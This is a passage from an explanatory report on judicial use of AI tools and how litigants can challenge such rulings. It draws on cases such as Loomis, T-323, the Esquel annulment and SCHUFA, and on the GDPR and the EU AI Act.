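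That reply works for visible mistakes, such as the errors in the Neals and Wingate orders that prompted the inquiry into how they were written. It works less well for omissions, which the party's own lawyer may also have missed. It also overlooks that an appeals court usually defers to a trial judge's findings of fact because she went through the evidence herself. If she read an AI summary instead, the appeals court has less reason to defer, but it can't take this into account unless somebody discloses that she used one.

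A stronger objection is that deliberation is secret. Many legal systems keep judges' notes, drafts and private discussions confidential, so that a judge can try out an argument and drop it without anyone using it against her. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the US Supreme Court disapproved of questioning a cabinet secretary about how he reached a decision, and compared him to a judge, who cannot be questioned in that way.

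A judge's prompts could reveal her deliberations. Suppose the judge in the burglary case asks a language model first for the best reasons to exclude the goods, then for the best reasons to admit them. She is doing her job well, but the losing side could quote whichever prompt helps it. A judge who expected this might stop testing her first impression, and her rulings would get worse.

Supporters of disclosure can answer that this secrecy protects a judge's thinking but doesn't extend to everything she reads. McNall named the tool and the task without revealing which way he had been leaning. An AI summary of the testimony is closer to a document in the case than to a private thought. This answer justifies disclosing the tool, the task and any summary of the evidence, but not Colombia's duty to publish the prompts. A court could keep the prompts sealed and let an appeals court open them if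 a party had a specific reason for doubt.

Opponents also point out that judges don't disclose what their clerks do, although a clerk may write most of an opinion. The code of conduct for American federal judges does let a judge consult her staff privately. But before she gets written advice from an outside legal expert, she must tell the parties whom she is asking and about what, and let them respond. A commercial language model is more like the outside expert, because the company that owns it doesn't work for the judge or answer to her, as a clerk does.

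If that comparison covered all software, it would justify too much disclosure. Legal databases have ranked search results for decades without anyone notifying the parties, and a duty that included them would add the same meaningless sentence to every ruling. It makes more sense to require disclosure for particular tasks, such as summarising evidence or drafting reasons.

Letting judges choose whether to disclose AI use also penalises the honest ones. Rodriguez drew suspicion for an experiment with AI that came too late to affect his ruling, and people in Simmons's study were sceptical of judges who consult algorithms. A judge who expects that reaction has a reason to keep quiet. The parties can't infer anything from her silence, because judges who never use AI are silent too. A general duty to disclose would remove much of the penalty, but only if judges knew what their staff did with AI,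 and several judges in the federal survey wrote that they didn't know.

### When the developer claims a trade secret

A party who knows about an AI tool and has its output may still be unable to find out how the tool works. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), the American law professor Rebecca Wexler examines how developers of risk scores and forensic software withhold their methods from defendants as trade secrets. A trade secret is information, such as a formula or source code, that is valuable because competitors don't have it.

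One of her main examples is a California case, *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015). Prosecutors had charged a man with a 1977 murder, partly on the basis of TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a DNA sample points to a particular person. The defendant asked for the program's source code, but an appeals court let the developer withhold it because the defendant hadn't shown that he needed it. A defendant can hardly show which part of the code matters before his expert has seen it.

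Wexler argues that courts in criminal cases shouldn't recognise any trade-secret privilege, which is a right to withhold evidence that would reveal a trade secret. She considers it unnecessary because a judge can issue a protective order that lets the defence examine the code but forbids any other use of it. Developers can reply that a leak can't be undone, and that testing a program on samples with known answers reveals more than reading its code.

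Tests show how often a program is right, but they can miss a fault that affects only some cases. In 2016 a federal judge ordered New York City's medical examiner to let the defence inspect the code of its own DNA program. The defence expert found that the program dropped data from some calculations in a way its users might not notice. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered access to TrueAllele, another DNA program, under a protective order. American courts disagree on whether the defence should get such access.

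Risk scores raise the same problem. Wexler describes how New York's parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez after COMPAS, the commercial risk score at issue in *State v. Loomis*, rated him high risk. Rodríguez found a wrong answer in his assessment, but he couldn't show whether it had affected the rating because the weights were secret.

The EU Court of Justice considered similar secrecy in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions entitled her to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula alone wouldn't be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed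 the result might be.

If the company claims a trade secret, it has to show the protected material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. National law cannot require that the company's interest always prevail.

An explanation of this kind could help the burglary defendant. In the simplified risk score described earlier, his risk of missing court was 35%, above the 30% cut-off. Without the other pending charge, his total $s$ falls from −0.6 to −1.1, and his risk becomes

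$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{1.1}} \approx 25\%$$

He would then know that the pending charge had made him "high risk". If prosecutors had already dropped the charge, his lawyer would know what to correct, information Rodríguez lacked.

For such a simple formula, however, the explanation also reveals the secret. Anyone who has the two percentages can work out the weight of a pending charge:

$$\ln\frac{0.35}{0.65} - \ln\frac{0.25}{0.75} \approx 0.48$$

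The true weight is 0.5, and the small difference comes from rounding. A competitor could recover the other weights in the same way. A court therefore can't fully protect both the defendant and the developer of a simple score. If the defendant may go to jail, protecting a short list of weights seems a poor reason to keep him from checking his score.

The ruling applies to courts mostly by analogy. The right covers automated decisions rather than decision aids in general. But in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the person who receives it "draws strongly" on it. Criminal courts come under a separate EU directive, which doesn't include the same right to an explanation. A language model has no short list of weights to explain. The closest equivalent would be to run the model several times with and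 without one fact in the file and compare the results.

Brazil and Colombia treat vendors' secrets differently. Brazil's CNJ requires a minimum of transparency but respects commercial secrecy, and a court needn't deposit a tool's source code in the national register if the licence forbids sharing it. Colombia's Higher Council of the Judiciary tells judges to avoid tools for legal research and summaries if they can't find out where the training data came from or how the tool works. Read literally, this advice would probably exclude most commercial language models, because their developers publish little about their training data.

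### What records an appeals court would need

An appeals court can reconstruct a tool's role only if the trial court saved the evidence at the time. Even if the same version of the tool is still available, running it again may give a different answer, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. The rules in Colombia and Brazil cover part of what it would need:

| Record | What it could show | Colombia | Brazil |
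|---|---|---|---|
| Date and time of use | Whether the judge saw the output before deciding | Date only | Automatic internal entry when AI helps with drafting |
| Prompts and uploaded files | A slanted question or an incomplete file | Prompts | Vendors may have to allow deletion of prompts |
| Full output | Omissions and errors | Only text the judge reproduced | A label in the log that AI was used |
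| Model and version | Whether an update changed the results | Tool, model and company | List of models and versions in the case system |
| System prompt and retrieved passages | Hidden instructions and missing precedents | No specific duty | General operating logs for high-risk tools, where technically possible |

Colombia puts its records where the parties can read them, whereas Brazil's are mainly for administrators. The CNJ says the internal entry is for statistics, monitoring and possible audits, and its chapters on transparency and users' rights don't entitle a party to see it. The CNJ also requires courts to keep the data sets for any model they develop until at least a year after they replace the model. A court could therefore still have an old model's data after deleting the question a judge asked the model.

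Confidentiality advice in England and Wales also makes records of AI use harder to keep. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary tells judges to turn off chat history in public chatbots where they can, partly because the provider should then permanently delete their conversations after 30 days. The advice doesn't cover the private court tool McNall used. But the parties in his case had 56 days to ask for permission to appeal, and a judge who asked a public chatbot a general legal question could lose the record almost four weeks before such a deadline.

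Storing the logs would cost little. A question to a tool like Pakistan's JudgeGPT, with ten retrieved passages and an answer, might come to 12,000 tokens, or about 50 kilobytes. At 100 questions per case, the logs for 100,000 cases would fit on one 500-gigabyte disk. Keeping such logs is also technically possible, since JudgeGPT's researchers were able to read its users' chats.

The greater difficulty is deciding who could read the logs. A complete log would contain confidential evidence and the judge's unfinished thoughts, and her superiors could use it to supervise her, as Chinese courts reportedly do with FaXin. None of the six systems described here has rules that provide for a full record that only an appeals court could open. A court could create one by sealing the log when the judge signs the ruling, keeping the key from her superiors and the vendor, and deleting the log once the time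 for appeals has passed.

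## How a party can challenge a ruling influenced by AI

A sealed log would help the burglary defendant only if a court accepted it as a reason to change the ruling, which courts have been reluctant to do. Appeals courts have overturned rulings that cite invented cases, but when a party objects to the judge's use of AI itself, higher courts have mostly let the ruling stand.

### Appealing a mistake

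A losing party who appeals usually has to show that the judge got the law or the facts wrong and that this affected the result. An invented citation is easy to attack because a lawyer can search for the case in a legal database, find nothing and tell the appeals court, which can repeat the search in a minute. Appeals courts also decide questions of law without deferring to the trial judge, and the party doesn't have to show where the citation came from.

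CBS News' *Georgia appeals court warns against AI-generated fake legal citations* describes a successful appeal in a race discrimination suit brought by three former employees of Henry County Schools. Their lawyer drafted the judge's order, as lawyers in American courts often do, and the judge signed it. The order relied on at least one case that didn't exist. On 10 June 2026 the Georgia Court of Appeals reversed parts of the decision, vacated the ruling on the federal discrimination claims and sent the case back. The order contained other legal errors, so the invented case alone may not have been enough to overturn it. A year earlier, in *Shahid v. Esaam*, the same court had thrown out a divorce order that cited non-existent cases.

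In both Georgia cases the judge had signed a lawyer's draft, so neither ruling shows how an appeals court would treat AI use in the judge's own office. In the Neals case, where an intern had used ChatGPT, the defendants' lawyers didn't need to appeal, because Judge Neals withdrew his opinion the day after they pointed out the errors. Pointing out errors to the judge is probably the cheapest remedy available, but it only gets the party a corrected ruling, and Neals's new opinion still went against the defendants.

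A biased summary is much harder to challenge. If the burglary defendant's lawyer argued at the hearing that he had refused the search, and the judge overlooked it, he has a strong appeal whether or not an AI summary caused the mistake. If his lawyer also missed the refusal in the police video, the appeals court will usually decline to consider it because she never raised it. He may then have to argue that she defended him badly, which is harder to prove.

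A summary can also be slanted without such an obvious omission. It might give the prosecution's account ten lines and the defence's three, or call one witness "consistent" and another "emotional". Every sentence could still be true. American appeals courts defer to a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong, so in a close case they would usually uphold a finding for either side. The defendant may have lost because of the summary, but his lawyer can't point to a false sentence in it.

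### Rulings with a chatbot's reply left in

In June 2025 a judge in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for robbery. The evidence included footage from nearby security cameras and an expert's comparison of the footage with the man and his car. The defence had asked the judge to exclude both, and he refused in section IV of his ruling. Directly above that section he had left a sentence in Spanish that means "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

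The man's lawyer appealed on other grounds, including weak evidence and a mistake about sentencing law. The appeal judges at the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel noticed the sentence themselves (*Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A*, 2025). On 15 October they annulled the conviction on their own initiative, ordered a new trial before a different judge and sent the file to the province's top court for a possible disciplinary case.

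They gave several reasons. Nobody could tell what the judge had asked the chatbot to do. One of the three pointed out that he might only have wanted smoother wording, or might have handed over the decision entirely. Removing the citations had also left the defence without the sources it needed to test the reasoning. The judge had apparently given the chatbot people's names, although Chubut's guidelines on AI require judges to anonymise such data. He had disclosed none of this. Carina Estefanía, who voted first, wrote that the court would never have discovered the AI use without the leftover sentence.

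The annulment lasted five months. The prosecutors took the case to the province's top court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, which reversed the annulment on 13 March 2026 in *Prov. del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. Under Chubut's code of criminal procedure, a court may annul a ruling only if an irregularity substantially affected a constitutional guarantee or caused a party concrete harm. The top court held that judges must follow the AI guidelines, but that breaking them doesn't make a ruling void. It also held that a judge's deliberation is secret and that he doesn't have to account for the materials he used. An appeals court may review only the reasons he published. A new panel must now decide the appeal on the grounds the man's lawyer originally raised.

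The top court's rule has a good argument behind it. A retrial is a drastic response to what may have been a request to tidy up some paragraphs, and a judge who had written every word himself could have reached the same result. But the rule also puts the defendant in a nearly impossible position, because he must show that the AI use harmed him and the judge has no duty to reveal the prompt that might show it. An appeals court could avoid both problems by deciding the disputed point itself, giving no weight to the reasons that the chatbot may have written. In Esquel, that would have meant ruling again on the camera footage and the expert's report, but the first panel thought it lacked the power to replace the trial judge in this way.

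An appeal court in Cagliari, Italy, took a similar view to Chubut's top court. According to UA.News' *Court in Cagliari upholds ruling containing fragment of judge's dialogue with AI*, which relays a Polish report, a judge in Oristano who handles small civil cases left part of a chatbot's answer in a ruling against a Sardinian company. In that fragment, the chatbot offered to phrase a paragraph in the style of a court ruling, in line with the approach already selected. The appeal court held that such traces don't prove that the judge let the chatbot interpret the law, assess the evidence or decide the case. The fragment gives this view some support, since it suggests that somebody had selected the approach before asking for the wording. The company has appealed to Italy's Supreme Court.

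A Colombian defendant on trial for sexual offences against a child had more success. Before closing arguments, his lawyers found a draft conviction in the electronic case file that already assessed the evidence and sentenced him to 18 years. El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial* reports that the draft showed signs of AI, and that Colombia's Supreme Court upheld his claim to due process and an impartial trial. The objection would have been nearly as strong if a clerk had written the draft without AI, because a judge who has a conviction ready before hearing the defence appears to have made up his mind. The case suggests that a party should look for an ordinary legal wrong, such as prejudgment, and treat the AI use as evidence of it.

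### *State v. Loomis*

A defendant can also argue that a decision aid made the procedure itself unfair, even if he can't point to a mistake in the ruling. The leading American case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The plea agreement let the judge take the dropped charges into account.

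The background report for Loomis's sentencing included a COMPAS assessment, in which he scored high on all three risk scales. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor still urged the judge to use them in sentencing. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

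Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the score violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, and made three claims:

1. *Accuracy.* The developer kept the formula secret, so he couldn't check that the judge had accurate information. The court replied that he had seen the same report as the judge and could correct the 21 answers listed in it, such as the number of his earlier arrests (12).
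2. *An individual sentence.* COMPAS predicts how groups of people behave, while the law entitles a defendant to a sentence based on his own case. The court accepted group data as long as the score was only one factor among several.
3. *Sex.* COMPAS takes a person's sex into account. The court held that this makes the score more accurate, and that Loomis hadn't proved that the judge relied on his sex. It did not decide whether this use of sex violates the separate right to equal protection, because Loomis hadn't raised that argument.

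The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited what judges may do with the scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. It also may not be the deciding factor in whether the court can safely supervise an offender in the community. The judge has to give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any report that contains a COMPAS score must list these limits and give judges five warnings:

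- The developer has refused to disclose how COMPAS weighs its factors and calculates its scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet tested it on Wisconsin's population. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
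- The developer designed COMPAS for prison and probation officials, who use it to decide on treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

These limits are hard to reconcile with the outcome. The sentencing judge cited the risk assessment as a reason for ruling out probation, which meant sending Loomis to prison. The higher court accepted this because the judge later said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without the score. Loomis's lawyer also conceded that he wouldn't have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

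A defendant who claims that the judge relied on an improper factor has to prove it by clear and convincing evidence, which he can rarely do if the judge says the factor made no difference. But a judge who has seen a risk score can't know what she would have decided without it, so her answer may be honest and still be wrong. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in a separate opinion, writing that judges may consider a COMPAS score but not rely on it, though it is hard to tell from outside which of the two a judge has done.

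The warnings may not do much either. They call for caution but don't specify how far a judge should discount a score of, say, eight out of ten. In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiment, warnings about a biased writing assistant made no difference, though the participants weren't judges. A later Wisconsin defendant has a better chance if he can show that the questionnaire contained a wrong answer, that the report lacked the warnings, or that the judge gave no reason apart from the score.

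### Colombia's judgment T-323

Colombia's Constitutional Court had an easier case, because the appeal judge had printed his exchange with ChatGPT in the ruling. The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) concerns a mother, whom the court calls Blanca, and her autistic son. Their health insurer was charging fees for his care, so she filed a *tutela*, a fast constitutional claim that doesn't require a lawyer.

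The Constitutional Court held that the judge's use of ChatGPT did not violate due process. He had reasoned his way to a decision before consulting it, so it had not taken over his role. The court ordered the insurer to stop charging the fees for the child's health care and to pay for transport to treatment for the child and a companion. It also urged judges and their staff to use AI with care and ordered the national judicial council to write guidelines, which led to the council's disclosure rules.

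The judgment also required the council to make the ruling known in every court. The council, the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), issued a plain-language guide for that purpose. The AI part of the case therefore gave a remedy to future parties rather than to Blanca's son, who already had a favourable ruling.

In *Copiar y pegar*, Giammalva Bonfigli compares T-323 with the Esquel annulment and finds that both courts relied on the right to a "natural judge", under which only a judge whom the law appointed before the events may try the case. Letting a chatbot decide a disputed point would violate that right. In practice, it mattered how much of the chatbot exchange each judge had shown. In Colombia the court could read the judge's questions to the chatbot and see where they came in the reasoning, whereas in Esquel the reviewing court had only one leftover sentence from the chatbot.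 A party who relies on T-323 has to show that AI replaced the judge's reasoning, which is much harder to prove when the judge hides the exchange.

### Data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises with safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, people can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. The word "solely" makes Article 22 hard to use against a court ruling, because a judge will almost always have signed the ruling.

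The SCHUFA ruling (C-634/21) of December 2023 made the word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR less of an obstacle, because it treats a score as an automated decision in itself when a decision-maker relies heavily on it. A lender had refused someone a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The EU Court of Justice rejected this because it would leave a gap in the applicant's legal protection. The lender doesn't know how the score was calculated, and the agency knows but could say that it decided nothing.

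It is unclear how much Article 22 of the GDPR helps someone whose judge used a decision aid. In the SCHUFA case, the German court that made the referral had found that a poor credit score almost always led to a loan refusal. In Dane County, commissioners who saw the risk score went against it in about a quarter of cases, so their reliance on it would probably be too weak for Article 22 even if EU law applied there. An overworked court that signed nearly every AI draft unchanged would come closer to the reliance found in SCHUFA. There is no well-known case in which a party has used Article 22 to overturn a court ruling.

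The burglary defendant's case would come under Directive 2016/680, which covers criminal justice, instead of the GDPR. Its Article 11 requires EU countries to ban solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone, unless a law authorises them and provides at least a right to human intervention. Each country writes its own version of the ban, so the defendant would have to rely on national law.

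People usually take data protection complaints to a national authority, which investigates for free. However, Article 55 of the GDPR bars these authorities from supervising courts "acting in their judicial capacity", because a government agency that could investigate judges might also put pressure on them. The EU Court of Justice reads that phrase broadly, and in a 2022 case (C-245/20) applied it to a Dutch court that had given journalists temporary access to case documents. Using AI to summarise evidence is much closer to a judge's work than giving journalists access to documents, so the authority almost certainly couldn't investigate it.

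Courts must still obey the GDPR, and a party can sue over a breach or complain to a special judicial body if the country has one. A vendor has less protection than a court. If it reused case files to train its own models, it would be acting for its own purposes, and the data protection authority could probably investigate it. A party might win compensation for a breach, but the ruling against her would stand.

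### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates tools before anyone complains about a ruling. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. The category includes similar tools for out-of-court dispute resolution, but not purely administrative software, such as a program that removes names from judgments before publication. The act also already bans systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime.

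Article 6 exempts a tool from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the outcome. The exemption can cover a tool that performs only a "preparatory task", and the act's introductory text mentions indexing, searching and translating documents as examples. A tool that summarises evidence should probably still count as high-risk, although a vendor could argue that a summary is equally preparatory, because the burglary case shows that leaving out one moment in a video can decide a ruling. The vendor first assesses whether the exemption applies and has to document that assessment, and the authorities can disagree later. The exemption never applies to a tool that profiles people, so most risk scores don't qualify.

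Developers of high-risk tools must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14, the person overseeing a tool must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. A court that uses the tool must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These rules are more specific than most judicial guidance, but they don't require anyone to measure how many errors a judge catches in practice.

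Two provisions would help parties directly. Under the first, courts must tell people when they use a high-risk AI tool to help make decisions about them. The second, Article 86, lets anyone harmed by such a decision demand a clear explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. A vague answer, such as "the judge used AI for support", should not be enough. But Article 86 only entitles the party to an explanation. To challenge the ruling, they would still have to persuade an appeals court that the explanation shows a legal error.

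Nobody can use most of this yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for court tools. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it probably won't help anyone before that date either, because it depends on the act's rules for classifying a tool as high-risk. Under the act's original transitional rules, public authorities also have until August 2030 to comply for systems already in use, unless the developer significantly changes their design.

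Enforcement against courts will also be delicate. Under the act, market surveillance authorities check high-risk tools and vendors can face large fines, but the authorities must not interfere with courts acting in their judicial capacity. An authority could therefore examine the summariser as a product, but not whether a judge relied too heavily on the summary in a particular case.

### Complaints, information requests and new laws

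Anyone can complain about a judge, usually without a lawyer or a fee. In the US federal courts, the complaint goes to the chief judge of the circuit, who must dismiss it if it concerns only whether a ruling was right. A complaint that a judge entered confidential medical records into a public chatbot might succeed, because it is about conduct. In Chubut, the top court reversed the annulment but confirmed that judges have a duty to follow the AI guidelines, which left room for discipline. Discipline may deter other judges, but it doesn't give the complainant a new ruling.

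Political pressure has sometimes worked better than a party's request in getting a judge to explain an order. Judge Wingate did not explain his error-ridden order to Mississippi's lawyers, and he disclosed his clerk's use of Perplexity only after Senator Grassley asked. But few parties can interest a senator in their case, and Grassley had no power to change the order.

A civic group in Poland, the ePaństwo Foundation, used freedom-of-information law to get information about the software that assigns cases to judges at random. The Ministry of Justice has run the program since 2018, and critics worried that whoever controlled it could send sensitive cases to friendly judges. The foundation asked to see the algorithm and sued when the ministry refused. In 2021 the Supreme Administrative Court ruled that the algorithm was public information, and the ministry published a description of it later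 that year. The dispute took more than three years and did not get anyone a new hearing. But the foundation didn't have to show that the software had harmed a particular party, which is where individual challenges tend to fail.

Lawyers and the public can have more influence before a court buys a tool. The contract for the Los Angeles pilot, for example, covers motions to suppress evidence. If the court had published a draft, public defenders could have asked the court to exclude those motions until someone had tested the tool on them. Courts generally don't have to consult anyone about these contracts. Defenders also have little spare time to read them, so a bar association may be better placed to review them.

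Legislators can also change what a party has to prove. Chubut's top court ruled as it did largely because the province's code doesn't list undisclosed AI use as a ground for annulment. The provincial legislature could add that ground, or it could take a milder step, such as requiring the appeals court to decide a disputed point afresh whenever the judge used AI on it without saying so. This rule would spare the defendant from proving what was in a prompt he can't see, and it would give judges a reason to disclose. Opponents could fairly object that lawyers would then claim AI use in every appeal, so the law would need to require some evidence first, such as a chatbot's sentence left in the ruling or a citation to an invented case.

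### One debtor's options

Suppose a debt collector in Germany sues a woman for €2,400 over a language course. She has no lawyer. She writes to the court that she cancelled in time and attaches her cancellation email as the last page of a long bundle. The judge has an AI tool summarise the file, and the summary leaves out the email. He orders her to pay on the ground that she never claimed to have cancelled. She suspects that he used AI but has no proof.

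The case is invented, but the deadlines come from German and EU law, and the cost of the appeal is estimated from the official fee scales.

| Route | Time | Cost | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a correction of the facts in the judgment | Two weeks to apply | Free | The same judge decides |
| Appeal | One month to file, then usually several months | About €2,000 if she loses | She needs a lawyer |
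| Constitutional complaint | One month to file after the last appeal fails, then months or years | No court fee | Only about 2% succeed |
| Request for her data under the GDPR | The court normally has a month to answer | Free | The court may refuse to reveal its judicial work |
| Explanation under the AI Act | Probably not before December 2027 | The act sets no fee | The court may call the summary preparatory |
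| Complaint about the judge | No deadline, and an answer in weeks or months | Free | It can't change the ruling |
| Campaign with a consumer group for a disclosure law | Years | Mostly her time | It comes too late for her |

She is most likely to miss the option of having the judgment's statement of facts corrected. In Germany, this statement counts as proof of what the parties said in court. If it repeats the AI summary's omission, the appeals court may start by assuming that she never mentioned cancelling. She has two weeks to request a correction, and a person without a lawyer is unlikely to know that.

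Her appeal may be stronger than she thinks, because she doesn't need to prove that the judge used AI. The email is in the court's file, and the German constitution requires judges to consider what a party tells them. An appeals court normally accepts the first court's findings, but it must look at them again if there are specific reasons to doubt them, and an overlooked email is a good reason. She would have a much weaker case if the summary had mentioned the email and described it as "an enquiry about cancelling". The judge would then have considered her evidence and read it differently from her, as judges are entitled to do.

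The cost may still stop her from appealing. If she loses the appeal, she will owe the court fee and both sides' lawyers' fees on top of the €2,400. She can apply for legal aid if she is poor enough and her case has reasonable prospects, but it doesn't cover the debt collector's costs if she loses. She might therefore want to find out whether the judge used AI before she appeals, by sending the court a free request for her data on the day the judgment arrives. If the court takes the full month to answer, she will have to file her appeal before she gets the answer.
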